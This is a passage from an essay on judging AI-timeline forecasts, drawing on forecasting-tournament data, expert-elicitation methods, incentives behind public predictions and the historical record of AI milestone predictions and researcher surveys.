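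So a forecaster should look at the researcher's earlier revisions. If someone has moved a timeline by a few months at a time for years and then moves it by five years, the company results are the better guide, and there is probably a substantial reason for the change. If someone moves a timeline five years earlier or later every year, the tournament results are more relevant. This is an inference from the two sets of results, because neither team tested how well small updaters do when they make a rare large update.

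### Later evidence

Atanasov and colleagues repeated their analysis with 175 superforecasters and found almost the same relationship between update size and accuracy, although the link between update frequency and accuracy was weaker. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend looking at how people update when a tournament's questions won't resolve for many years, which is very close to the problem with AI timelines. But their new analysis uses the same Good Judgment Project data, so it is not an independent replication. They also stress that the relationships are correlational, which makes them more useful for choosing forecasters than for improving one's own forecasts.

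Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has questions on technology as well as politics, and some stay open for years. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the crowd's forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more, with a correlation of 0.262 between movement and the Brier score. The calculation counted movement only in the second half of each question's life, to limit the influence of poor early forecasts. This doesn't show that updating made the forecasts worse, because surprising news causes movement and also makes questions hard to forecast, however well people update. Wide swings in AI timelines may likewise reflect the difficulty of the question more than the skill of the people answering it.

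Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, matched 203 Metaculus questions with news items, producing 1,613 pairs. They asked language models for a probability before and after seeing the news, and compared the change with the change in the crowd's forecast. The models generally changed their forecasts too little or inconsistently. The best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time.

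Part of that gap may reflect an unfair comparison, because the crowd's change covered everything that had happened since the question opened, while the models saw one news item. But when Yuan and colleagues supplied the whole series of items, the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often. Asking only for the direction of the change worked better, and one model's agreement rose from 34% to nearly 49%. Like the people in Augenblick and colleagues' card experiments, the models were better at judging which way evidence pointed than how far to move.

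These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence of how a current leading model would answer a forecaster who asked how far to move after an announcement. They do suggest that the forecaster could check the model's answer by asking separately for the direction and the strength of the evidence.

### From many short questions to one long one

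The tournament's forecasters attempted an average of 113 questions each, but a typical AI researcher has only one well-known timeline, so an observer can learn much less from the size of a researcher's update.

A rough calculation shows by how much. The average forecaster in the sample updated on 43 questions, or about 21 in each half, and the average magnitude in one half had a correlation of 0.79 with that in the other. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate how reliable a shortened test would be, gives the reliability of a single question from that of k questions:

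r₁ = r / (k − (k − 1)r)

If all questions are equally informative, r = 0.79 and k = 21 imply a reliability of about 0.15 for one question. The correlation of 0.45 between magnitude and accuracy then shrinks to about 0.2, so update size on a single question explains only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. One large revision is therefore very little evidence that a researcher is a bad forecaster, though many revisions of the same timeline provide somewhat more evidence.

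The type of question also matters. Most of the tournament's questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it did not. Atanasov and colleagues write that the link between update size and accuracy was significant in every check they made, but their appendix contains an exception. The estimated effect was 0.087 standard deviations for deadline questions where nothing happened, but only 0.028 for all the others, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those other questions, so the link may be real but hard to detect.

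The difference may arise because good forecasts drift downwards when the event doesn't happen, so a large upward update is usually a false alarm. When the event does happen, good forecasts have to rise at some point, and they may rise steeply. A question about an AI milestone has a deadline only because the forecaster chose one, and nobody knows yet whether the milestone will arrive by then. The tournament offers the least support for distrusting large updates when the milestone does arrive by the deadline, which is the case that someone worried about short timelines most needs to get right.

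Atanasov and colleagues accept that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in professional sport, where a single event can change a season, or in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. They doubt that sudden political change would have reversed their findings, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. AI progress may be closer to the drug trials if regime shifts are frequent. A report like METR's makes months of unpublished data public in one day, much as a drug trial does.

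The time between forecasts also affects the comparison. Two forecasts on an 81-day question are at most 81 days apart, while public statements about AI timelines can be years apart. A researcher who goes from 20% to 60% in four equal yearly steps has an average update magnitude of 0.10. A researcher whose views change in the same way, but who says nothing more until the fourth year, has a magnitude of 0.40. Before calling an update large, an observer should check how much time has passed since the researcher's last forecast.

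### Private updates and public announcements

Professionals who publish forecasts under their own names behave differently from tournament forecasters, who could change a number in private without explaining why. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, studied about 100 forecasters a year in Bloomberg's survey of US inflation forecasts from 2010 to 2019. Bloomberg subscribers can see each institution's current forecast, the date it last changed and the average forecast.

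New inflation figures came out every month, but these professionals changed their forecasts in only 43% of months. When they did, the average change was 0.25 percentage points, which is large when annual inflation is often around 2%. They revised less often as the end of the year approached, even though information was still accumulating. Sometimes they changed a long-term forecast in response to news but not the short-term one, which is hard to explain if they were reporting everything they believed.

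Baley and Turen explain this with a model in which forecasters update their private beliefs smoothly, by Bayes' rule, but incur a fixed cost each time they publish a change, so they wait until the gap between their belief and their published number is large enough. According to a Barcelona School of Economics summary of the research, such costs can include reworking a model, justifying the change to supervisors or clients, and the risk of looking indecisive.

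The model reproduces the abrupt revisions in the survey and much of the apparent overreaction. A published revision contains all the news since the previous one, so it looks too large when compared only with the latest news. When Baley and Turen looked only at months when forecasters revised, and removed the influence of the average forecast, the measured overreaction shrank.

AI researchers have similar reasons not to announce small changes, and most have no monthly survey to prompt them. Suppose a researcher starts at 20% and each month sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Their private probability rises to 24%, 28%, 33%, 38%, 43% and 49%. If they announce only the last figure, the public sees a jump of 29 points, although the probability never rose by more than six points in a month. Reporters will probably connect the jump with whatever happened in the sixth month, even though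 that month's evidence was no stronger than the first month's.

A forecaster who had followed the same evidence would have estimated about 43% the month before and should now estimate 49%. Making another large update because of the announcement would count the evidence from the first five months twice.

Gradual private change can't explain every abrupt announcement. The AI Futures Project had published forecasts less than three months before its November revision, and Christiano had given risk estimates ten weeks before his interview, so any change in their views happened within those periods. Readers can better tell when forecasters changed their minds if they publish often, which is a good reason to prefer forecasters who publish on a schedule.

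The same reasoning applies to researchers who have not announced anything. In the example, the researcher's public forecast was still 20% in the fifth month, though their private one had reached 43%. Someone who compares one researcher's new timeline with another's from a year earlier may see a disagreement that no longer exists. The older forecast deserves less weight the longer it goes without an update, unless the researcher has recently confirmed it.

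## Whether eminence predicts accuracy, and how it sways other forecasters

Onlookers can learn little about a researcher's skill from the size of one revision, so many rely on reputation instead. Deferring to a famous researcher makes sense if famous researchers forecast better than obscure ones. Nobody can yet test that on the arrival of advanced AI, but ecologists, economists and psychologists have tested it on questions with known answers. When an eminent person speaks first, other people change their estimates, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

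### Status and accuracy in other fields

One of the most direct tests is reported in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). Burgman, McBride and colleagues held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in life-science fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology, ranging from relative novices to scientists with decades of experience. Participants briefly described their careers to one another, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer test questions about the workshop's subject. A person's status was the average score they received from the others. Everyone then answered between five and ten factual questions, drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments, and answered them again later, usually after a group discussion.

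The table shows how strongly status correlated with other measures. In the last two columns, a positive figure means that higher-status people were more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Years of experience | Publications | Accuracy, first answers | Accuracy, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
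| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Peer status correlated with experience in all six workshops, but its correlation with publications was statistically significant in only two. None of its correlations with accuracy was significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify the best performers, and that the only way to do so is to test people.

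The figures support a link between eminence and accuracy slightly more than that conclusion suggests. Nine of the twelve correlations between status and accuracy are positive, and in groups this small a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. Averaging the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of just under 0.2 in either round, which narrowly misses significance. Ten or fewer questions also give only a rough measure of accuracy, which would make any real relationship look weaker. A weak advantage for high-status people therefore seems more likely than none, but on these figures status explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

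A later study found even less evidence that eminence predicts accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than people who had published nothing, with ranges that contained the true value about 15 percentage points more often. But additional publications didn't improve calibration further, and the gap may be due to chance, because the researchers looked for about a dozen possible effects. Age, title, employer, experience and self-rated knowledge made no clear difference. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those their peers had nominated as experts.

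The findings are similar for academics who predict the results of experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked them to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a task. Accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank or experience with the setting. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, found some evidence that eminence predicts accuracy. They asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees whether other laboratories could repeat well-known results. Researchers with a higher h-index, which rises with the number of much-cited papers someone has written, were slightly more accurate. Those who worked closer to the topic seemed to be less accurate, and the more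 confident forecasters did clearly worse. However, none of the five replications with results succeeded, so the most pessimistic forecasters got the best scores. We can't tell from five failures whether eminent researchers were better judges or only more pessimistic. Forecasters face the same problem when they credit an AI researcher with foresight after a run of events in one direction.

Such findings carry over poorly between tasks, as the results for gender show. On the reef questions, women were more accurate and less overconfident than men, although participants had nominated 85 men and only 37 women as experts. In the cancer study, women were more optimistic than men and therefore less accurate.

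### Fame and political forecasting

The evidence on public fame is less favourable than the evidence on scientific standing. In *The problem with punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock summarises a twenty-year project in which hundreds of experts made thousands of predictions about world affairs. Experts who specialised in good news gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while those who specialised in bad news gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. At those rates, both groups would have had better Brier scores if they had answered 50% to everything.

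Tetlock calls experts devoted to one big theory hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. The hedgehogs made more mistakes but attracted more attention. Marquette University Law School quotes a passage from his book saying that doctorates, years of experience and even access to classified information made virtually no difference to accuracy. The same page calls fame the only consistent predictor, with more famous experts doing worse. This overstates the case, since whether an expert was a hedgehog or a fox also predicted accuracy. The link with fame may also arise because broadcasters choose confident guests, rather than because fame makes anyone's judgement worse.

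In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions, despite their worse averages. An AI researcher may likewise owe much of their reputation to one early, correct bet. If 100 people each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of success, about five will be right. Those five will become much better known than the other 95, but if their successes were luck, their next bold predictions will also have a 5% chance of success.

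### What a leading researcher may know

Most of these studies compare experts with other experts, so they don't show that AI researchers know no more about AI than lay people do. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study did better as a group than non-experts, but no better when the task was only to rank the incentives. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do.

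Leading AI researchers see some evidence before the public does, and they may also be better at judging it, for example at telling whether a higher benchmark score reflects a more capable model or an easier test. Reputation itself can also be useful evidence. In a study by Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, 25 people, mostly early-career psychologists, predicted whether 25 published findings would replicate. The more accurate participants were more likely to mention reputation, such as that of a research field, among their reasons.

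Tetlock's result for classified information is evidence against giving much weight to inside access, but access is probably more useful in AI, at least for forecasts about the next year or two. An AI company's internal measurements concern the progress that a timeline predicts, while a secret report about a foreign government may be little help in predicting what that government will do next year.

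Knowing a field well is different from being able to predict when developments in it will happen. Hemming and colleagues distinguish substantive expertise (knowledge of a subject) from the ability to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances and the ability to express it accurately in numbers and probabilities. A career in AI research heavily rewards substantive expertise. Researchers often learn within days whether an experiment worked, but may wait decades to learn whether a predicted date was right. Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement in weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and unambiguous, and warn against assuming the same elsewhere. Tetlock makes a similar distinction in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), calling political experts very good at asking insightful questions and imagining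 possible futures, but not very good at forecasting.

A forecaster can therefore rely on the researcher for one part of a question and on other evidence for the rest. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 if a reported acceleration is real, and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the forecaster gives the acceleration a 40% chance of being real, the overall forecast is 29%. If a specialist who has examined the data convinces the forecaster to raise that 40% to 80%, the overall forecast should rise to 43%. The specialist may put the milestone at 75%, but that number includes a view about how long such accelerations last, which the specialist's work may not have tested.

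### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Where status is a poor guide, an analyst can test experts directly. The best-known method is risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that experts answer two sets of questions. One set covers the unknown quantities the client cares about. The other contains calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst has or will soon get. For each quantity, experts usually give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

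The analyst then scores each expert's statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified example with 10 questions, such an expert's 90% ranges would miss the true value at least twice 26% of the time and at least four times only 1.3% of the time. An expert who misses two therefore scores 0.26, and one who misses four scores 0.013. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of statistical accuracy get no weight. If the expert who missed four questions scored twice as high for informativeness as the one who missed two, the product would still be only about a tenth as large.

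Many experts do badly on this test. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke writes in Resources, a research institute's magazine, that about 75% of the experts in a larger set of 49 studies failed at the usual 5% level. He adds that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons".

The method works only if some experts are consistently better than others, and the same 49 studies are good evidence that they are. Cooke's team repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to remove any lasting difference in skill. In 31 of the studies, the best real expert beat the best shuffled one in at least 70% of the shuffles. If the original differences had been luck, this should have happened in only about 15.

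Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, also tested whether weighting experts by performance helps on new questions. The answers to a client's questions rarely become known, so they used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. A forecaster who worries mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

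Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers. In these studies, the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.65 times the error from combining their full distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times the error from combining them with equal weights. Using performance weights instead of equal ones therefore reduced the error by only about 12%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' medians averaged more than 500, while the combined distribution had a median of 286 with equal weights and 230 with performance weights. One reason averages of medians can fail like this is that a few experts can be wildly wrong. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the errors in experts' single-number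 forecasts appear to have very fat tails, which can make their averages unstable.

Critics doubt that analysts can measure experts' skill well enough to base weights on it. Bolger and Rowe made this case in a prominent critique, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). A reply with the same title (2015) objected that they had not used the extensive public data on performance. Earlier checks on that data had given mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the analyst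 tests the combination on that question.

The inventor of the method co-wrote the most favourable evaluations, so independent tests are especially useful. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the Classical Model to the reef forecasts and found that performance weights could improve the group's estimates, but that nobody could guarantee this in advance. Supporters and critics can agree that weights should not come from prestige. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, advise against basing weights on citations, peer ratings or anything else except performance. The ecologist Mark Burgman told Pursuit, in *Harnessing the power of experts*, that all five teams in the US intelligence tournament concluded that earlier accuracy on similar questions was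 the only useful guide.

A forecaster weighing AI timelines could ask researchers for ranges on quantities that will be known within months, such as benchmark scores, the computing power of new data centres or the share of a company's code that AI writes. Ten such questions would expose severe overconfidence. They would be less helpful for judging how well a researcher can date a distant milestone, because someone could predict next spring's benchmark scores very well and still misjudge how those scores relate to automated research.

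### How a prominent speaker changes a group

People quickly agree on who deserves deference. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94. The correlation was high even in groups of strangers who had heard only a minute or so about each person. If everyone in such a group defers to the same colleague, they will all share that colleague's error.

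Suppose ten forecasters privately estimate the probability of a milestone, with answers ranging from 10% to 40% and averaging 25%. A famous researcher then says 60% without giving reasons, and each forecaster moves 30% of the way towards 60%. Their forecasts now range from 25% to 46% and average 35.5%. To an outsider, the group would seem more alarmed and more united, although its members had learned only one person's estimate.

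Jan Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this kind of narrowing in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border, several times. Those who saw other people's answers between rounds moved closer together and grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. None of the students had special authority, so people converge even without a leader. A respected speaker would presumably also influence which estimate they converge on.

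Effects can be stronger when people speak in turn. In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence because what earlier speakers said seems to outweigh it. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory in the 1990s. Students guessed which of two urns was in use, one with two-thirds light balls and the other with two-thirds dark. Each student privately saw one ball from the urn and then announced a guess. If the first two students both guess the light urn, a third who draws a dark ball should still agree with them, because two light balls outweigh one dark one. The fourth student is then in the same position as the third, and so on, so ten identical guesses may reflect the evidence of only two balls.

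A cascade can start immediately when the first speaker is eminent. Suppose eleven people play this game, and the other ten all repeat the first speaker's guess because they believe it is stronger evidence than two balls. If the first speaker saw only one ball, like everyone else, the group will be right 67% of the time. If all eleven had shown their balls and followed the majority, they would have been right 88% of the time.

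Debates about timelines are less extreme, because people can state probabilities and give reasons. A forecaster who hears another person's estimate of 60% and moves only from 20% to 30% shows some doubt about that estimate. Readers lose that information when a reporter writes only that experts now expect AI sooner.

### Private estimates, Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method is the most common procedure for limiting these effects when researchers collect expert judgements. Experts answer a questionnaire on their own, a facilitator circulates the group's answers without names, and everyone answers again. Without names, participants can't give an answer more weight because a famous person wrote it, and junior members don't have to contradict a senior one in public.

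Delphi can improve accuracy over successive rounds, but Hanea and colleagues point out that it doesn't always. Answers may converge without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems to improve only when the feedback includes people's reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts don't talk to one another, they may also struggle to clear up misunderstandings about what a question means.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) tries to add discussion while keeping anonymity where it matters most. Participants study the question and make a private first estimate. They then see one another's estimates and discuss the reasons for the differences with a facilitator's help. Afterwards, each person makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. Participants may know who said what during the discussion, but nobody has to defend a final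 number in front of the group or agree to a consensus.

Several tests suggest that the sequence helps. Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, and in five of them the final group average did about as well as the most highly regarded person, or better. In the sixth, on risk analysis, that person was the second most accurate in the group and slightly beat the average. On the reef questions, 36 of the 44 people who changed their best estimates became more accurate. When Wintle and colleagues used the protocol, 254 judgements improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same, and the average Brier score improved by 0.03.

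Those gains are modest, and it isn't clear that discussion caused them. Part of the improvement might have come from thinking about the question a second time. Hemming and colleagues had no control group that did this without seeing other people's answers, and all of Wintle and colleagues' groups went through the discussion.

The evidence that IDEA avoids herding is more encouraging. The median reef participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, so if anything participants clung to their first answers. Hanea and colleagues used the protocol in the same US intelligence tournament as the Good Judgment Project, and found that discussion left the dependence between people's answers effectively unchanged. Large groups may also be unnecessary, since combining all 58 people who finished the reef study gave results no better than those of an average group of five to nine.

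A public announcement about AI timelines reverses almost every step of IDEA. The most prominent person usually speaks first, under their own name, and their forecast spreads faster than their reasons. A team that keeps a shared forecast can restore the order by collecting members' private probabilities before anyone discusses the news. Someone can then circulate the researcher's argument without the name or forecast, and members can discuss it and re-estimate privately.

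### When boldness pays and when agreement pays

Forecasters with a public reputation may also have reasons to announce something other than what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks a milestone has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while 20 rivals all predict it will come later. If everyone who turns out to be right shares the credit equally, agreeing with the rivals gives the researcher a 75% chance of one twenty-first of the credit, or less than 4% of it on average. Predicting arrival by the end of 2027 gives a 25% chance of all the credit, so the researcher can expect about seven times as much credit from a forecast they think is probably wrong.

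In 1999, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied forecasters' incentive to seek publicity, using forecasts of US economic growth. In their model, employers pay forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy, so even forecasters with identical information make different predictions. Consistent with the model, the forecasters in their data with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

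Bold predictions benefit forecasters only if being wrong does them little harm, and Tetlock found that pundits who claim too much rarely suffer for their mistakes. He told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) quotes his description of experts, the media and the public as "locked in a symbiotic triangle", since each gets something from confident predictions.

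Forecasters have reason to herd when being wrong could damage their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why in 1990, using the example of managers. Skilled managers tend to see the same truth and make similar choices, so a manager who agrees with the others looks more skilled. If they all turn out to be wrong, they share the blame. A researcher with evidence for an unusual date may therefore keep quiet, and a consensus can last after everyone has privately lost confidence in it. When a respected person publicly breaks with that consensus, many others may follow within days because it is now safe to say what they already thought.

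Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even allowing for accuracy. The same may be true of AI researchers. If so, a junior employee who makes a bold forecast has resisted more pressure to conform than an eminent researcher who does the same, and the eminent researcher's forecast is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

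### Changes of mind that cost the speaker something

An announcement is more informative when the speaker had reasons not to make it. Suppose a researcher benefits from short timelines, and a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2028. The forecaster thinks the researcher would announce an earlier date with 60% probability if the milestone will arrive by then and 30% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so this announcement raises the forecast to 33%. The researcher would rarely announce a later date, perhaps with 2% probability if the milestone will arrive by 2028 and 8% if it won't. That announcement is four times as probable if the milestone will be late, so it should lower the forecast from 20% to about 6%.

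To use this reasoning, a forecaster has to work out which announcements would hurt the person making them, and often the same announcement could both help and hurt. People with company roles may gain from predicting early dates, which make the company's products look powerful to investors and recruits, but early dates can also bring regulation and public alarm. Anthropic's statements about its own acceleration call for caution because it was preparing to sell shares at the time, yet they also invited demands to slow down. The harm is probably clearer for an employee who publicly says that progress has disappointed the company.

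Safety advocates have a comparable interest in short timelines. If AI is close, their work is more urgent, and donors and officials may pay more attention. Most advocates, like most company executives, presumably believe what they say, but they still have the incentive. They can also lose credibility through false alarms. Kokotajlo lost some when he moved to later dates in 2025, because newspapers treated the change as a retreat. Christiano is both a safety researcher and an OpenAI board member, so it's hard to tell from either role which way his interests lean.

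Committed sceptics have also built audiences and reputations, which depend on AI falling short. Like believers, they risk little by repeating an old forecast. A sceptic who moves a date later after a disappointing model gives onlookers little new information. One who concedes that progress has been much faster than expected has more to lose, so the revised date deserves more weight than the same date from a long-standing believer.

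Even when researchers stand to lose something by publicly changing their minds, doing so shows only that they probably mean what they say. A sincere researcher can still be a poor forecaster, so the announcement can't be more informative than the researcher's private judgement. The speaker may also lose less than it seems, because reversals attract attention. In November 2026, an admission of having been "seriously wrong" made a headline. Before giving a reversal extra weight, a forecaster should check what the speaker gained from it, including any new job, book or funding that arrived at about the same time.

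## The record of expert AI predictions

The studies of eminence and accuracy come from other fields, but AI researchers have published dates for AI milestones since the 1950s. Enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show that the early ones were far too optimistic, while most recent ones have been too cautious about what AI systems can do. A forecaster who wants to correct a new prediction for past errors has to decide which part of this record applies to it.

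### The pioneers

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". Simon's second deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's by about 2000, and neither prediction had come true. The online list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes all three claims.

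Other early predictions were similar. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the six predictions from before 1980 in one well-known collection all put AI sooner than the collection's median of 30 years. AI Impacts (2015), a page on the same data, puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, the same as tossing six heads in a row. But responses to a larger survey from the same era were not unusually optimistic, so the famous pioneers may have been more hopeful than their colleagues.

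The field has probably repeated this mistake less often than some people claim. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts and found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have centered more on expert systems, which were commercial programs for narrow tasks. People who say that experts have wrongly promised human-level AI in every decade are therefore probably counting predictions about something else. The foundation also found little diversity among the individual forecasts it graphed. About 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

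### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these forecasts. Two other researchers had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

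The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but one cluster put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. It included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

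One explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. Another is the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy. They rejected it because only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the author's expected death.

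Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data has no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that a person relied on expert intuition without giving other reasons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

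Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. The share that predicted AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% for researchers who worked on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups were small, but the differences suggest that occupation affects people's dates. They don't show which group's dates are more accurate. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* attributes part of the experts' optimism to selection, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, and estimates the resulting bias in decades.

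AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the sample with only 65 predictions, although the median date is 2030 in both versions. Clustering at around twenty years isn't evidence that the predictions are wrong. A researcher who said "twenty years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, which seemed like a stock answer then but looks much more plausible in late 2026.

Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can only be proven wrong by being too early. Suppose ten people in 1990 had named dates ten years apart, from 2000 to 2090. By 2026, three of them would have been wrong, all by being too early, even if one of the other seven had named the right date. The 15 failures in Armstrong and Sotala's data therefore show that some people's predictions were too early, but they can't show that predictions in general were.

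Much of the record is still unresolved, as statements by prominent researchers a decade ago show. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, quotes the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng as saying that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, refused to look more than five years ahead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a distribution for AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Although 2025 has passed, it is too early to say that his distribution was wrong.

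### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys avoid the bias towards people who choose to make public predictions, but they are still biased by who chooses to answer. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress* (not the 2020 paper of the same name).

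| Asked in | Answers used | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

In the early surveys, Grace and colleagues got responses from 21% of the 1,634 authors they contacted in 2016, and Zhang's team from 20% of the 2,652 they contacted in 2019. Neither team found serious bias. But 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia, and academics were more likely than others to respond in 2019, so the surveys are weaker evidence of what researchers at AI companies think, and those researchers may have private evidence. Citations and seniority did not predict a respondent's dates in 2016, but where they had gone to university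 did. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

From 2016 to 2022 the median date hardly moved, although the milestone in the 2019 survey was somewhat easier to reach, so its similar date may hide a shift towards later forecasts. Zhang's team also recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match answers from 49 of them, whose combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group, but there was no sign that these researchers were moving towards earlier dates three years before the release of ChatGPT.

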